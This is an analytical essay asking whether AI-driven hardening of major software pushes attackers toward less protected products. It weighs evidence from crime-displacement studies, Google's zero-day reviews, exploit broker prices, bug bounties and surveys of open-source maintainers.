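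Small studies can easily miss displacement. The median experiment with extra policing in high-crime spots had fewer than 30 spots in each group, according to Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) in *Place-based interventions at scale*. They therefore worked with the city of Bogotá on a much larger experiment.

In 2016 the city picked 1,919 street segments (stretches between two intersections) with moderate to high crime and randomly assigned them to get more police patrols, better city services, both or neither. Police increased their patrols from 92 to 169 minutes a day on 756 segments for eight months. The city improved services such as lighting and clean-up on 201 segments, and 75 segments got both treatments. Blattman and colleagues then compared untreated segments within 250 metres of a treated one, those 250 to 500 metres away, and those farther off.

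Crime on the treated streets fell only a little, and the fall was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for spillovers. Their best estimate was that the measures prevented about 100 reported crimes on those streets while the city's total rose by about 800, or 2%. That implies about 900 extra crimes elsewhere, or about one for every 86 of the nearly 78,000 other street segments within 250 metres, which is too few for a study of 30 hot spots to detect.

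The figure of 900 can't be taken literally as displacement, because it would mean that offenders committed nine crimes nearby for every one they gave up on a patrolled street. The 90% confidence interval for the change in the city's total crime also includes zero. The firmer result is in the version Blattman and colleagues published in 2021, which rules out the possibility that the programme cut total crime by more than 2%.

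The estimated increase was all in property crime, which rose by 990 reported crimes, while violent crime fell by 177. The researchers thought this made sense because a thief stopped on one street still needs money and can steal on the next, while a fight that the police prevent may never take place. If that is right, protecting some software could push attacks onto unprotected software, since many attackers want money.

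However, *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (Zhong, 2025) reanalysed the same data and found the opposite pattern. To test whether their result could be due to chance, Blattman and colleagues had used a computer to repeatedly reshuffle which streets got patrols, then checked how often the reshuffled data showed as big a difference as the real data. This works if patrols had no effect anywhere. But if patrols reduced crime on the patrolled streets, that alone can make the test come out positive, even when no crime has moved. In Zhong's simulations, a test of this kind falsely detected spillovers about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate.

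Zhong's own test uses only the streets that had no extra patrols in either the real assignment or the reshuffled one. It detected displacement of violent crime up to 125 metres from the patrols, significant at the 10% level after a correction for testing several distances. It detected no displacement of property crime at any distance. Zhong suggests that some violence, such as contract killing, is a business that can relocate. That may be right, but the earlier result would have been just as easy to explain. Because the two tests gave opposite results for the same streets, they provide little evidence about which offenders move.

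In Fortaleza, Brazil, the highway police block a street for five or six hours, stop about a hundred vehicles and leave. Their commanders try to make the places and times unpredictable. Carvalho and Guerra (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, studied 3,423 of these roadblocks from 2012 and 2013. They divided the city into 2,562 hexagons, each covering a few blocks, and compared every hexagon with itself at the same time and on the same weekday in other weeks.

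Carvalho and Guerra found that an average police roadblock reduced violent crime by 35% in the hexagonal area where it was set up, with no displacement to places up to 1.5 kilometres away. Crime at the site rose by about 6% in the six hours after the police left, then dipped over the following two or three days, so they found no overall shift to later times either.

Nearly all the "violent crimes" in this study are robberies (65,860 of 69,243), and the rest are murders. The offenders therefore mostly wanted money, and they apparently did not move to nearby areas to get it. Carvalho and Guerra think uncertainty may prevent displacement. A robber who runs into a roadblock has little time to work out where the police are and plan around them before they leave. Attackers don't face that uncertainty with a repaired browser, which stays repaired and gives them months to find another target. Bogotá's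 eight months of steady patrols are a closer parallel, and the results there were less encouraging.

### Protection that thieves can see

The economists Charles Clotfelter, in the 1970s, and Steven Shavell, in 1991, analysed what happens when people buy their own protection against crime. If thieves can see the protection, they may steal from a neighbour instead. Suppose a lock costs $50 and saves its owner $100 in expected thefts, but $80 of those thefts move next door. The owner will buy the lock, even though the two households together spend $50 to avoid $20 of theft.

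Hidden protection creates the reverse problem. A hidden alarm, like a secret scan, can also protect people without alarms. Buyers ignore that benefit to others, so people buy too few alarms.

The car tracker Lojack lets us compare the two cases, because American owners had it in secret while Ford advertised it in Mexico. It is a radio transmitter the size of a deck of cards, hidden in the car. When the owner reports a theft, someone activates it remotely and the police follow the signal.

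In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) studied Lojack in the United States, where nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had a tracker. They found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was available and more modestly in the rest of the state. NBER's summary of their work, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports that every three trackers in those central cities prevented about one theft a year. Other crimes did not change appreciably. Owners who paid for a tracker, or their insurers, received less than 10% of the benefit, and the rest went to other people in the city.

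In Mexico, the company running Lojack made an exclusive deal with Ford. Starting in 2001, certain new Ford models in four states came with a Lojack tracker at no extra charge. Dealers publicized this, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to examine what thieves did instead.

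Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, from 247 a year to 128. In states without the programme, thefts of the same Ford models rose by 52%, or about 22 cars a year. Thefts equal to about 18% of the reduction had therefore moved to other states. Most of them moved to the closest states, up to about 320 kilometres away, where the risk to these models more than doubled.

Gonzalez-Navarro avoided an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison because thefts might have moved to the untreated states that would have served as controls. The main estimates instead compare each group of cars with its own past, allowing for trends in each state. A second version used only the most distant states as a control group and found the same increase in thefts of unprotected Fords.

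Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, even in the states with the trackers. Gonzalez-Navarro's explanation is that thieves were supplying the spare parts market, and a buyer who needs a door for a particular Ford cannot use one from another model. When the parts trade lost its supply of a model in Mexico City, it got the same model from another state instead of switching to different models nearby.

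For software, this means the nearest target, equivalent to an unprotected Ford in the next state, is a copy of the protected product that nobody has updated, followed by a rival product that does the same job. An attacker whose customers pay for access to iPhones can't satisfy them with a flaw in a dental booking system. But a ransomware gang can extort money from any company that can't work without its computers, so it may find the booking system a good substitute.

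The 18% figure is also limited because it covers only unprotected cars of the models in the programme, and far more thefts were of other models. For those other models in the protected states, the estimate was 298 fewer thefts a year, with a standard error of 236. The data are therefore compatible with an increase of up to about 165, which would more than offset the 119 thefts that the trackers prevented on protected cars. The long tail of software poses the same problem, because it is so large that a change too small to measure could outweigh the entire change in well-known products.

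In Mexico, car owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the tracking service after the first year, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't see who had stopped paying. Theft of these cars was down 51% in their first year on the road and still down 44% in their second. Similarly, a software maker known to be a member of Project Glasswing might deter attacks even on products it hasn't scanned yet, at least until someone tries to attack one.

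Visible protection doesn't always harm the neighbours. Since 1999, the Netherlands has required burglary-proof windows and doors in all new homes. *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* (Vollaard and van Ours, 2011) found that the rule reduced the yearly burglary rate in new homes from 1.1% to 0.8%. Results in an earlier version of the paper suggested that burglars also avoided older houses beside new ones, even though they can generally recognise a new house. The effect on older homes in general was ambiguous, and there was no sign of a switch to bicycle theft or theft from cars.

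Burglars may choose a street before they choose a house, and decide that a street full of new homes isn't worth visiting. Some small programs may similarly benefit from the software around them. An attacker who breaks into a badly written phone app still has to escape the sandbox that the phone's maker built around it. If the maker has used Mythos Preview to repair that sandbox, the app's users are safer too. A small company's web server on the open internet has no such sandbox around it.

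### Crime online

Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) argue in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* that ideas about place and crime can be applied to computers. They propose treating a website, a service or a piece of software as a "cyberplace", defined by its location, state and function, so that researchers can identify the ones most likely to attract crime. They compare regular patching to the upkeep of a building, which shows outsiders that somebody is paying attention. The paper mainly reviews other research, and the comparison doesn't show how many attackers leave a well-kept cyberplace for a neglected one.

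Measurements of displacement online have mostly concerned law enforcement. In an early study, Png, Wang and Wang (2008) examined attacks around the times when governments acted against hackers. They found only limited evidence that enforcement deterred attackers at home, but attacks from other countries increased substantially after enforcement in the United States. This is a change in where attacks came from, and the victims could have been the same people as before.

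Hui, Kim and Wang (2017) studied denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. They used attacks recorded in 106 countries between 2004 and 2008 to test the effect of the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that commits its members to outlaw hacking and help each other investigate it. Enforcing the treaty reduced attacks by at least 11.8%, except in countries that had opted out of parts of the international cooperation. They also found evidence of displacement, which suggests that attackers who work across borders respond to differences between countries, even though distance is no obstacle to them.

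Anyone can buy a denial-of-service attack from websites called booters, often for a few tens of dollars a month. In December 2018 the FBI and its partners shut down a group of them and made arrests. Collier, Thomas, Clayton and Hutchings estimated in 2019 that attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Customers presumably needed time to find another seller they trusted, and the surviving sellers needed time to take them on. A study of those ten weeks alone could therefore miss any later displacement.

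The closest online parallel to protecting one product and leaving another unprotected is the introduction of chip cards. British shops switched to chip-and-PIN in the mid-2000s, which made a stolen or copied card much less useful in them. In the following years, telephone and internet fraud rose, because a website can't check the chip. Criminals also took copies of British cards abroad and used them in machines that still read the magnetic stripe. But people were also buying far more online by then, which would explain some of the rise in internet fraud.

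None of these studies follows attackers from one piece of software to another, but they show that online offenders respond to obstacles and that some move elsewhere. Displacement therefore probably isn't limited to street crime.

### What carries over to software

In street crime, distance limits displacement. Offenders prefer places they know, and travelling farther takes more effort and carries more risk. An attacker on the internet can reach a server in Peru as easily as one in the same building, but learning an unfamiliar kind of software takes effort. Somebody who has spent ten years on browser compilers may know nothing about hospital scheduling systems, and such gaps in knowledge probably kept many attackers in their own specialities.

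AI is likely to make unfamiliar software less of an obstacle to attackers. A model that can read and explain unfamiliar code spares the attacker much of the learning, even if it is weaker than the models defenders have. The findings about familiarity come from offenders who had to learn every new skill themselves, so those findings may make unprotected software look safer than it is.

Software protection is partly visible to attackers. Anthropic published the names of its first partners, much as Ford's dealers advertised their trackers, and software makers often publish update notes describing the flaws they have fixed. Attackers can tell from this that someone has been working on a product, but not how many flaws remain. By Shavell's reasoning, the visible protection should push attackers towards other products.

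Attackers' uncertainty about which other programs have been scanned probably protects unscanned software less than Lojack protected American cars without trackers. Lojack helped police catch thieves. They made three times as many arrests for stolen cars with trackers as for those without, and in Los Angeles the signals led them to 53 workshops where thieves took cars apart. A thief who guessed wrong could go to prison, but an attacker who spends a month on a secretly scanned program and finds the flaws gone loses only that month, unless the defender can also catch intruders.

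A burglar who moves next door breaks into one more house, but an attacker who finds a flaw in a small product can use it on every customer who hasn't installed a fix. If a gang gives up on a browser and turns to a program that 400 clinics use, that one decision could produce 400 break-ins this year and none the next, after the clinics have updated. Street crime totals are fairly steady because they combine thousands of separate decisions. Attacks on small software come in clumps, so one gang could account for most of a year's apparent displacement.

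The 26% from Guerette and Bowers is the share of checks in which reviewers saw signs of displacement. It doesn't measure how much crime moved, so it can't be used to predict that about a quarter of the attacks prevented on protected software will reappear elsewhere. Suppose ten schemes each prevent 100 crimes, and three of them show signs of displacement. If 20 crimes moved in each of those three, then 60 of the 1,000 prevented crimes moved, or 6%. If all 100 moved in each, the share is 30%. A reviewer counting positive findings would record "three out of ten" in both cases.

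The 18% from Mexico is a share of crimes, but it depends on conditions in Mexico, where thieves needed parts for particular models and unprotected cars of those models were a few hours' drive away. Spies and ransomware gangs look for different things in a substitute target, so the share of attacks that moves and the software they move to will differ for each.

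## Did attackers move when browsers and phones became harder to attack?

Over the past decade, Apple, Google and Microsoft have made browsers and phones much harder to break into, while most other software has had far less attention. This is the closest earlier case to Project Glasswing. Attackers started using more zero-days against corporate products such as firewalls, and Google cites the hardening as one reason. But in the best-documented cases, attackers switched from one part of a phone or computer to another, and most of the corporate products they targeted came from large vendors, not from the long tail.

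### Seven years of zero-days

Google's researchers publish a yearly review of the zero-days that attackers are known to have used. The review separates end-user products (phones, operating systems, browsers and ordinary applications) from enterprise products, which are made for organisations. Many enterprise zero-days are in firewalls or in virtual private network (VPN) gateways, which let employees reach their employer's network from home.

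The figures for 2019 to 2023 come from *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024), and most of those for 2024 and 2025 from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). The 2024 figures for security products and vendors are from Censys' *Google Data Shows Fewer Zero Days in 2024*.

| Year | Zero-days | End-user | Enterprise | Enterprise share | In security or network products | Enterprise vendors hit |
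|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 33 | 29 | 4 | 12% | – | 4 |
| 2020 | 34 | 25 | 9 | 26% | – | 7 |
| 2021 | 106 | 81 | 25 | 24% | – | 13 |
| 2022 | 62 | 40 | 22 | 35% | – | 17 |
| 2023 | 97 | 61 | 36 | 37% | 9 | 21 |
| 2024 | 78 | 42 | 36 | 46% | 20 | 18 |
| 2025 | 90 | 47 | 43 | 48% | 21 | – |

Google revises these counts as investigators discover older attacks. It has since raised the 2023 total from 97 to 100, and its first count for 2024 was 75. The increase for security and network products between 2023 and 2024 may be partly due to a change of category, because the 2023 figure covers only security software and devices.

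Charrier and colleagues counted 20 vendors of all kinds that had exactly one zero-day each in 2025. Microsoft, Google and Apple had several each, which brings the total to at least 23 vendors, up from 20 in 2024.

Whether the table suggests displacement depends on the starting year. Since 2021, end-user zero-days have fallen by 34 and enterprise zero-days have risen by 18, as if about half of the lost attacks had moved. Since 2022, both have risen, by 7 and 21 respectively. Because 2021 was a record year for end-user products, their count would probably have fallen even if no attacker had moved. The enterprise share has grown from any starting year, but it could have done so without any attackers leaving browsers.

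Google's figures for 2026 can't be added to the table because they include n-days. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reported that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributed the increase to attackers quickly writing exploits for high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days.

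### From one part of a phone to another

Stone and colleagues expected the vendors' success to lead to "actors increasingly targeting wider and more varied products" as the old methods stopped working. Charrier and colleagues forecast much the same for 2026. The two reviews' most specific evidence for this comes from inside the hardened products.

Many Chrome exploits used to rely on use-after-free errors, in which a program gives up a piece of memory but keeps using it, so an attacker can fill that memory with something harmful. In 2022 Google announced MiraclePtr, which makes many of these errors useless to attackers. In 2023, for the first time, none of the known Chrome zero-days was a use-after-free. But attackers used eight Chrome zero-days that year, only one fewer than in 2022. Across browsers, attacks shifted to the JavaScript engine and to components that several programs share.

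Something similar happened in Windows. In 2019, more than half of the Windows zero-days were in Win32k, the part that draws windows on the screen. Microsoft made it harder to attack, and by 2023 attackers were using flaws in many other components. This took more work, because they had to learn each component and write exploits for it.

By 2025 attackers were also going around Chrome's sandbox. All the sandbox escapes that Charrier and colleagues examined went through the underlying operating system or hardware, for instance through the drivers for Qualcomm's or Arm's graphics chips, rather than through a general flaw in the sandbox. Neither company was among the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing. A product can therefore depend on code from a supplier that lacks the best tools, even if the product's maker has them.

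Samsung phones provide an example of attackers settling for less. Between July 2024 and February 2025, several suspicious pictures turned up on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. The attack seems to have worked like this:

1. The victim received a picture over WhatsApp and tapped on it, which saved it to the phone.
2. A Samsung service that scans saved pictures for AI features opened it automatically.
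3. The picture made Samsung's image library write data outside its allotted memory, which let the attacker run code.
4. That code could read every photo and video on the phone, because the library ran without a sandbox of its own.

Taking over the whole phone would normally require several flaws in a row. This attack needed one, in a library that lacked some standard protections. Google hasn't confirmed that attackers used this flaw before Samsung fixed it, but two zero-days from 2025 worked the same way.

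These cases are good evidence of displacement because the attackers kept the same aim but changed their route. They also suggest that attackers who can no longer exploit one component look for a weak one near it well before they consider a different product.

### What the counts leave out

Hardening can increase the number of zero-days Google counts. If an attacker used to need one flaw to take over a phone and now needs three, a single attack adds three to the total. The eight zero-days in Apple's iOS in 2023 came from four chains of flaws, and several of the chains found in 2025 used three or more flaws.

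Attackers can usually break into a firewall or similar device with one flaw. In 2025 Google counted 15 zero-days in phone operating systems and 14 in edge devices, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. If every phone attack used three zero-days, there would be five ways into phones and 14 into edge devices. The shift towards enterprise products could therefore be larger than it appears from the table.

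Google also counts only the attacks that someone detects and discloses. It counted 19 browser zero-days in 2023 and at most eight in 2025. Charrier and colleagues think the drop shows that hardening works, but they add that attackers have become better at hiding. Attacks on edge devices are also hard to detect, because the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers usually doesn't run on them. The counts for browsers and edge devices are both probably too low, and nobody knows which is further off. Better detection may explain some of the growth in enterprise zero-days, but Google thinks it still misses many attacks on edge devices.

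Attackers may also continue without needing zero-days. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) warned against treating a 40% drop in zero-days, from 69 in 2021 to 41 in 2022, as a clear win, partly because Android fixes took so long to reach phones that attackers could keep using flaws that were already public. Adding records from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, later raised both counts by about half, to 106 for 2021 and 62 for 2022.

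### Different attackers with different aims

If hardening browsers led attackers to switch targets, some who used to attack browsers should now be attacking firewalls. Google identified the motive behind 58 of the zero-days from 2023. Spyware companies that sell to governments accounted for 24, government spies for 24, and criminals for 10.

The spyware companies didn't move to other targets. All 24 of their zero-days were in phones and browsers. Their customers want a particular person's messages and location, which a company's firewall doesn't contain. Similarly, the Mexican car thieves needed parts for one model of Ford and couldn't use parts from any other. In 2025 Google attributed more zero-days to these companies than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since it began tracking them.

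The criminals were already attacking mostly corporate software. The best example is the extortion group FIN11, which used several zero-days in an old file transfer product made by Accellion in late 2020 and early 2021. It used three more zero-days in 2023. In 2025, extortionists who claimed a link to a brand that FIN11 had used stole data from customers of Oracle's E-Business Suite, and they hit at least one customer weeks before Oracle had a fix. Stone and colleagues explain that file transfer products appeal to such groups because the sensitive documents are already there, so the thieves don't have to make their way through the rest of the victim's network. Nothing in this history suggests that FIN11 would have preferred to attack browsers.

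Government spies are the group most likely to have moved. In 2025, just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security products. Chinese groups, the most active of them, used at least ten zero-days that year, compared with five in 2024 and twelve in 2023. A spy who wants a ministry's files can get them through an employee's browser or the ministry's VPN gateway, so each is a reasonable substitute for the other. But showing displacement would require tracking particular groups as they moved from browsers to gateways, and the reviews don't include that.

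Attackers also had other reasons to target gateways. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*, Google pointed to the lack of monitoring and to the fact that a single flaw is often enough to take control. Many of the flaws were also basic. In 2025 attackers could often get in because a device failed to check their input or whether they had permission. Spies might well have chosen these devices even if browsers had stayed as weak as they were in 2015.

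There may also be more devices to attack. Remote work put many VPN gateways on the internet after 2020, and Stone and colleagues note that more technology means more opportunities. Google doesn't divide its counts by the number of devices in use, so the risk to each device may have grown less than the totals.

However, neither remote work nor browser hardening easily explains very sudden changes. *Open Source is the Tip of the Iceberg*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, cites a Verizon report in which the exploitation of edge devices increased eightfold in one year. Such a sudden increase is more likely to come from attackers copying each other. Charrier and colleagues believe that Chinese groups have become better at sharing exploits, and that more of them now attack the same flaw soon after it becomes public.

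Hardening probably led some spies to attack corporate devices instead of browsers, but these figures can't show how many. The case that criminals and spyware companies made the same move is weak.

### Mostly large vendors

Even if all the growth in enterprise zero-days were displacement, it would be weak evidence about payroll programs. SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025's 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises* lists 25 zero-days in Microsoft products, 11 in Google's and 8 in Apple's, which is nearly half of the total. Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti and VMware were also frequent targets. Cisco and Broadcom, which owns VMware, were launch partners of Project Glasswing, so some of the products that attackers turned to after the last round of hardening are protected in this one.

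The 20 vendors with one zero-day each in 2025 account for 22% of the total. This group is the closest the series comes to measuring the long tail of small vendors, though it can include very large ones.

Attackers do sometimes target small vendors. In 2023 the enterprise vendors with the most zero-days were Ivanti and North Grid, with three each. North Grid is a Japanese company that makes file-sharing software, and attackers were not known to have used a zero-day in its products before. Attackers also used a flaw that year in WinRAR, a file-compression program from a small developer with a huge number of users. Microsoft and Google have had years of practice at writing fixes that stop an attack, but Stone and colleagues observe that vendors in this position have to learn how under pressure.

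The series shows that the shift Google describes is mainly from one group of well-known products to another. Like the KEV catalogues, it probably misses many attacks on small products, so the few it records don't show that attackers avoid those products.

### What brokers offer for exploits

Exploit brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. Some publish price lists, which could show whether hardening made attacks more expensive. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) collects many of these offers, along with the few known sales. The 2012 column is from a *Forbes* market survey, and the other columns show the most each broker said it would pay.

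| Target | *Forbes*, 2012 | Zerodium, 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $100,000–250,000 | $500,000 | $2 million | $5–7 million |
| Android phone | $30,000–60,000 | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Chrome | $80,000–200,000 | $80,000 | $500,000 | $3 million |
| Microsoft Word | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | – |
| Web servers (Apache, IIS) | – | – | $250,000 | – |
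| Website software (WordPress and similar) | – | – | $100,000 | – |

The offers within a row are not all for the same kind of attack. For example, Zerodium's top phone prices in 2019 were for attacks that work without the victim tapping anything. Even so, offers for phones and browsers have clearly risen a great deal.

Exploit prices can rise because exploits have become scarcer or because buyers want them more. Scarcity should reduce the number sold, while higher demand should increase it. Sales are secret, but the number of zero-days found in real attacks is a rough substitute for the number sold. Browser zero-days have become less common since 2021 and 2022 while offers for Chrome exploits have gone up, which suggests scarcity. Phone zero-days fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 and then rose back up to 15, so higher demand may also have raised phone exploit prices.

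The brokers have given both explanations. In September 2019 Zerodium offered more for Android attacks than for iPhone attacks for the first time. Paganini (2019) quotes the company as saying that Android's security was improving with every release. Zerodium also cut its offer for iPhone attacks that need one tap, citing market trends. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) also lists better security as a possible cause of the higher Android price, along with the release of Android 10.

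Four years later, SecurityWeek reported that the Russian broker Operation Zero had raised its top offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million "due to high demand on the market". Phones hadn't become a hundred times harder to attack, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the increase. By August 2025, according to the compilation, the company's founder had lowered the top offer to $2.5 million.

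Competition between brokers can raise prices too. According to ForkLog, Crowdfense had more money and made Zerodium's $2.5 million look unattractive. ForkLog also says that faster updates from Apple and Google have shortened the useful life of exploits. Geenens (2026) argues in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* that AI may shorten it further, because someone else is more likely to find the same flaw and get it fixed. A buyer should pay less for an exploit that will last three months than for one that will last two years, so prices could fall even as software gets safer.

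### Offers and sales

The published offers are advertisements, and a broker can announce $20 million without paying it. The clearest evidence of payments comes from the case of Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor who stole eight exploits and sold them to Operation Zero. He received $1.3 million, an average of about $162,500 per exploit.

The $20 million offer was 124 times as much, but it is too simple to treat this as the gap between advertised and real prices, as the compilation does. The offer was for a complete attack on a phone, while the stolen exploits may have been parts of attacks or for other products. A 2022 study cited in the compilation is probably a better guide, and it found that sales usually closed at 30–70% of the advertised maximum.

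Adobe Flash once played videos in most browsers. Leaked emails show that the Italian spyware company Hacking Team paid $45,000 for a Flash exploit in 2013, $40,000 in 2014 and $39,000 in 2015. Zerodium's list from November 2015 offered $80,000, but that price included a way out of the browser's sandbox, and Hacking Team's sellers were free to sell the same exploit to others.

There is much less evidence of exploit prices for corporate products. In 2024 a seller on a criminal forum asked about $30,000 for an exploit for Fortinet's VPN software, or $60,000 for sole use of it. Crowdfense's maximum price for one Chrome exploit would have bought 50 of these. The Fortinet price was probably low because such exploits were fairly easy to make, not because attackers weren't interested, since Fortinet's products are common targets.

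If attackers had moved from browsers to corporate devices, the extra demand should have raised the price of exploits for those devices, unless sellers could easily produce more exploits. One year's asking price can't show whether the price rose. The price lists are therefore good evidence that browsers and phones became more expensive to attack, but not that the attackers who gave up on them went elsewhere.

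None of the listed offers is for flaws in software like payroll programs or booking systems. Brokers sell mainly to governments, which would rarely need such flaws. Criminals who find them can use them without a broker, so this software may be unsafe even if no price is listed for its flaws.

The lists are also too old to show how AI has affected the market. Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that prices of up to $9 million prove AI hasn't made valuable flaws easy to find. But Crowdfense was already offering $9 million in 2024, before the models that led to Project Glasswing existed. Vlcek's company, AISLE, also sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. He argues more persuasively that the most valuable flaw to use against an ordinary company is in its VPN, file transfer or email system, which fits FIN11's choices.

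### Bug bounties in 2026

Bug bounties also favour well-known products. Apple's top reward is $2 million, according to the compilation, while the average bounty for the browser-extension flaws that Carlini and colleagues studied was $501. Google paid more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, and has since adjusted its Android and Chrome rewards to favour the most valuable reports, as Pesoli and colleagues describe.

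Prizes at hacking contests are another kind of price, and they can be higher for corporate software than for browsers. At China's Tianfu Cup in 2019, the top prize of $200,000 was for breaking out of a virtual machine on VMware's ESXi, which companies use to run many servers on one computer. A successful attack on Microsoft's Edge browser earned $55,000.

In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty programme for open-source software. Automated submissions had risen sharply and many were invalid, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). The company had complained in March about reports of flaws that didn't exist or hardly mattered. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) notes that other technology companies have had the same trouble.

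The cost of checking reports can make a bounty unaffordable even if the flaws are as valuable as ever. Suppose each report takes $200 of staff time to check. If one report in 20 is valid, the company spends $4,000 on checking for every real flaw, before it pays any reward. If AI tools lower the share of valid reports to one in 100, it spends $20,000. A closed bounty is therefore weak evidence that the flaws have become less valuable or harder to find. But closing it removes one reason for outside researchers to look for flaws, and an attacker who finds one can still use or sell it.

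## How much software is left outside, and who maintains it?

Nobody has counted the world's software, but lists of exploited vulnerabilities give some idea of how much lies outside the programmes. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts 884 vulnerabilities, in 672 products from 518 vendors, for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in 2025. Project Glasswing had about 200 members by June 2026, many of them in fields such as power and healthcare. Browsers and operating systems, which its first members covered best, accounted for only 74 of the 884 vulnerabilities.

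Attackers were therefore attacking less protected software before any of the programmes existed. But 672 products is a tiny fraction of all software, so most small products may well have escaped attack, as the fixed-cost argument predicts.

A model that finds vulnerabilities makes software safer only if someone receives the report, someone writes a fix, and the fix reaches the computers that run the software. How likely that is depends mostly on who is responsible for the software.

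| Kind of software | Who could receive a report? | Who could write a fix? | How would it reach users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects run by volunteers | A maintainer, sometimes with no private channel | The same maintainer, in spare time | Users and other products must take the new version |
| Abandoned open-source code | Often nobody | Anyone, since the code is public | Each user must find the fix or replace the code |
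| Products past their vendor's support | The vendor, if it still exists | Usually only the vendor, which has stopped | Usually it wouldn't, so owners must replace the product |
| Products from small vendors | The vendor, if it answers | A few developers with other work to do | Through the vendor's updates |
| Software written in-house | The organisation that uses it | Its own developers, if they are still there | The organisation installs it directly |

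These kinds overlap. A small vendor's payroll program may contain a library that its author abandoned in 2019.

### Volunteers

In mid-2024 Tidelift, a company that sells businesses support from open-source maintainers, surveyed more than 400 of them. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports that most were unpaid. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* quotes Tidelift's chief executive saying that pay helps maintainers meet security requirements. That may be true, but Tidelift has a financial interest in the claim, and paid maintainers may do more security work because their projects are larger and need more of it.

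The usual figures on quitting come from Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, which reports that 22% of maintainers had quit one of their projects and another 36% had considered it. The most common reasons were competing demands from life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%), while 38% said the pay didn't make the work worthwhile. These figures are older than they look, since Grams's original post of the same title dates the survey to late 2022. They also cover quitting a single project, which another maintainer may have taken over, but people who have left open source altogether are unlikely to answer a survey of maintainers.

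Newer evidence is more limited. It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* describes a study in which the psychologist Miranda Heath reviewed the academic literature and 57 texts from the open-source community, and interviewed seven developers. The software company Sentry paid for the study. The interviews can show how burnout happens, but seven are too few to show how common it is. Linux Foundation Research's *AI Security Survey* (2026) was still collecting responses in June, so the best figures on pay and quitting date from before maintainers began receiving large numbers of valid reports from AI models.

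Even very popular projects can depend on a few people. The Linux Foundation and Harvard published a census of widely used packages in 2022, and in one of its datasets 136 developers had written more than 80% of the code added to the top 50. Glasswing partners and other companies have the most reason to scan and support those packages. A library with a few hundred users is likely to have one maintainer or none.

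Some maintainers are poorly prepared to receive vulnerability reports. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers* (2024) surveyed 80 maintainers and interviewed 22. Some still let people report vulnerabilities in public, where attackers can read the report before a fix exists, and others ignored reports. This was true even of maintainers whose projects had already had vulnerabilities.

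GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, recommends that each project include a file called SECURITY.md that explains how to report a flaw. In *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects*, Kanaji, Reid and colleagues (2025) sampled 711 public discussions about these files and found that 79.5% were requests to add one. This shows that many people looking for the instructions couldn't find them, but not how many projects lack the file, because projects that have it rarely get such requests.

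Pesoli and colleagues argue that as finding flaws becomes easier, most of the work shifts to checking and fixing them, which volunteers do on nights and weekends. They propose that companies that rely on a project scan it themselves and send the maintainer tested fixes instead of suspected flaws. The maintainer then has to review a change instead of investigating a problem, which is much less work. But this works only for projects that some company knows it depends on.

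### Abandoned code

Companies often don't know what they depend on. Black Duck, which sells software audits, publishes an annual summary of what its auditors find in commercial code. The 2026 edition, *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis*, covers 947 codebases (each one all the source code of a single product or system) in 17 industries, according to Digitalisation World's *2026 OSSRA report*. SC Media's *Open source vulnerabilities per codebase surge* reports that 93% of the codebases contained open-source components with no development activity for at least two years, and 92% contained components at least four years out of date.

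The 93% is a share of codebases, not components, which may make the problem look worse than it is. If only 1% of open-source components were inactive, a codebase with 300 randomly chosen components would still have a 95% chance of containing at least one inactive component. Inactive code also isn't always abandoned. A library that does one simple job may need no changes for years, and its author may still answer email.

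The increase in codebases with inactive components more likely reflects a change in Black Duck's sample or method than a wave of maintainers quitting in a single year. The *2024 OSSRA Report* (Bals, 2024) put the share at 49%, two years before the latest figure. SC Media describes the change in the latest year as fairly small, so nearly all of the increase came between the 2024 and 2025 reports.

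Because abandoned open-source code is public, an outsider with a good model can find a flaw in it and write a fix. But only the missing maintainer can publish a new version under the project's name, so the fix may stay in a separate copy that existing users never hear about. An attacker can read the same code and exploit a flaw without anyone's permission.

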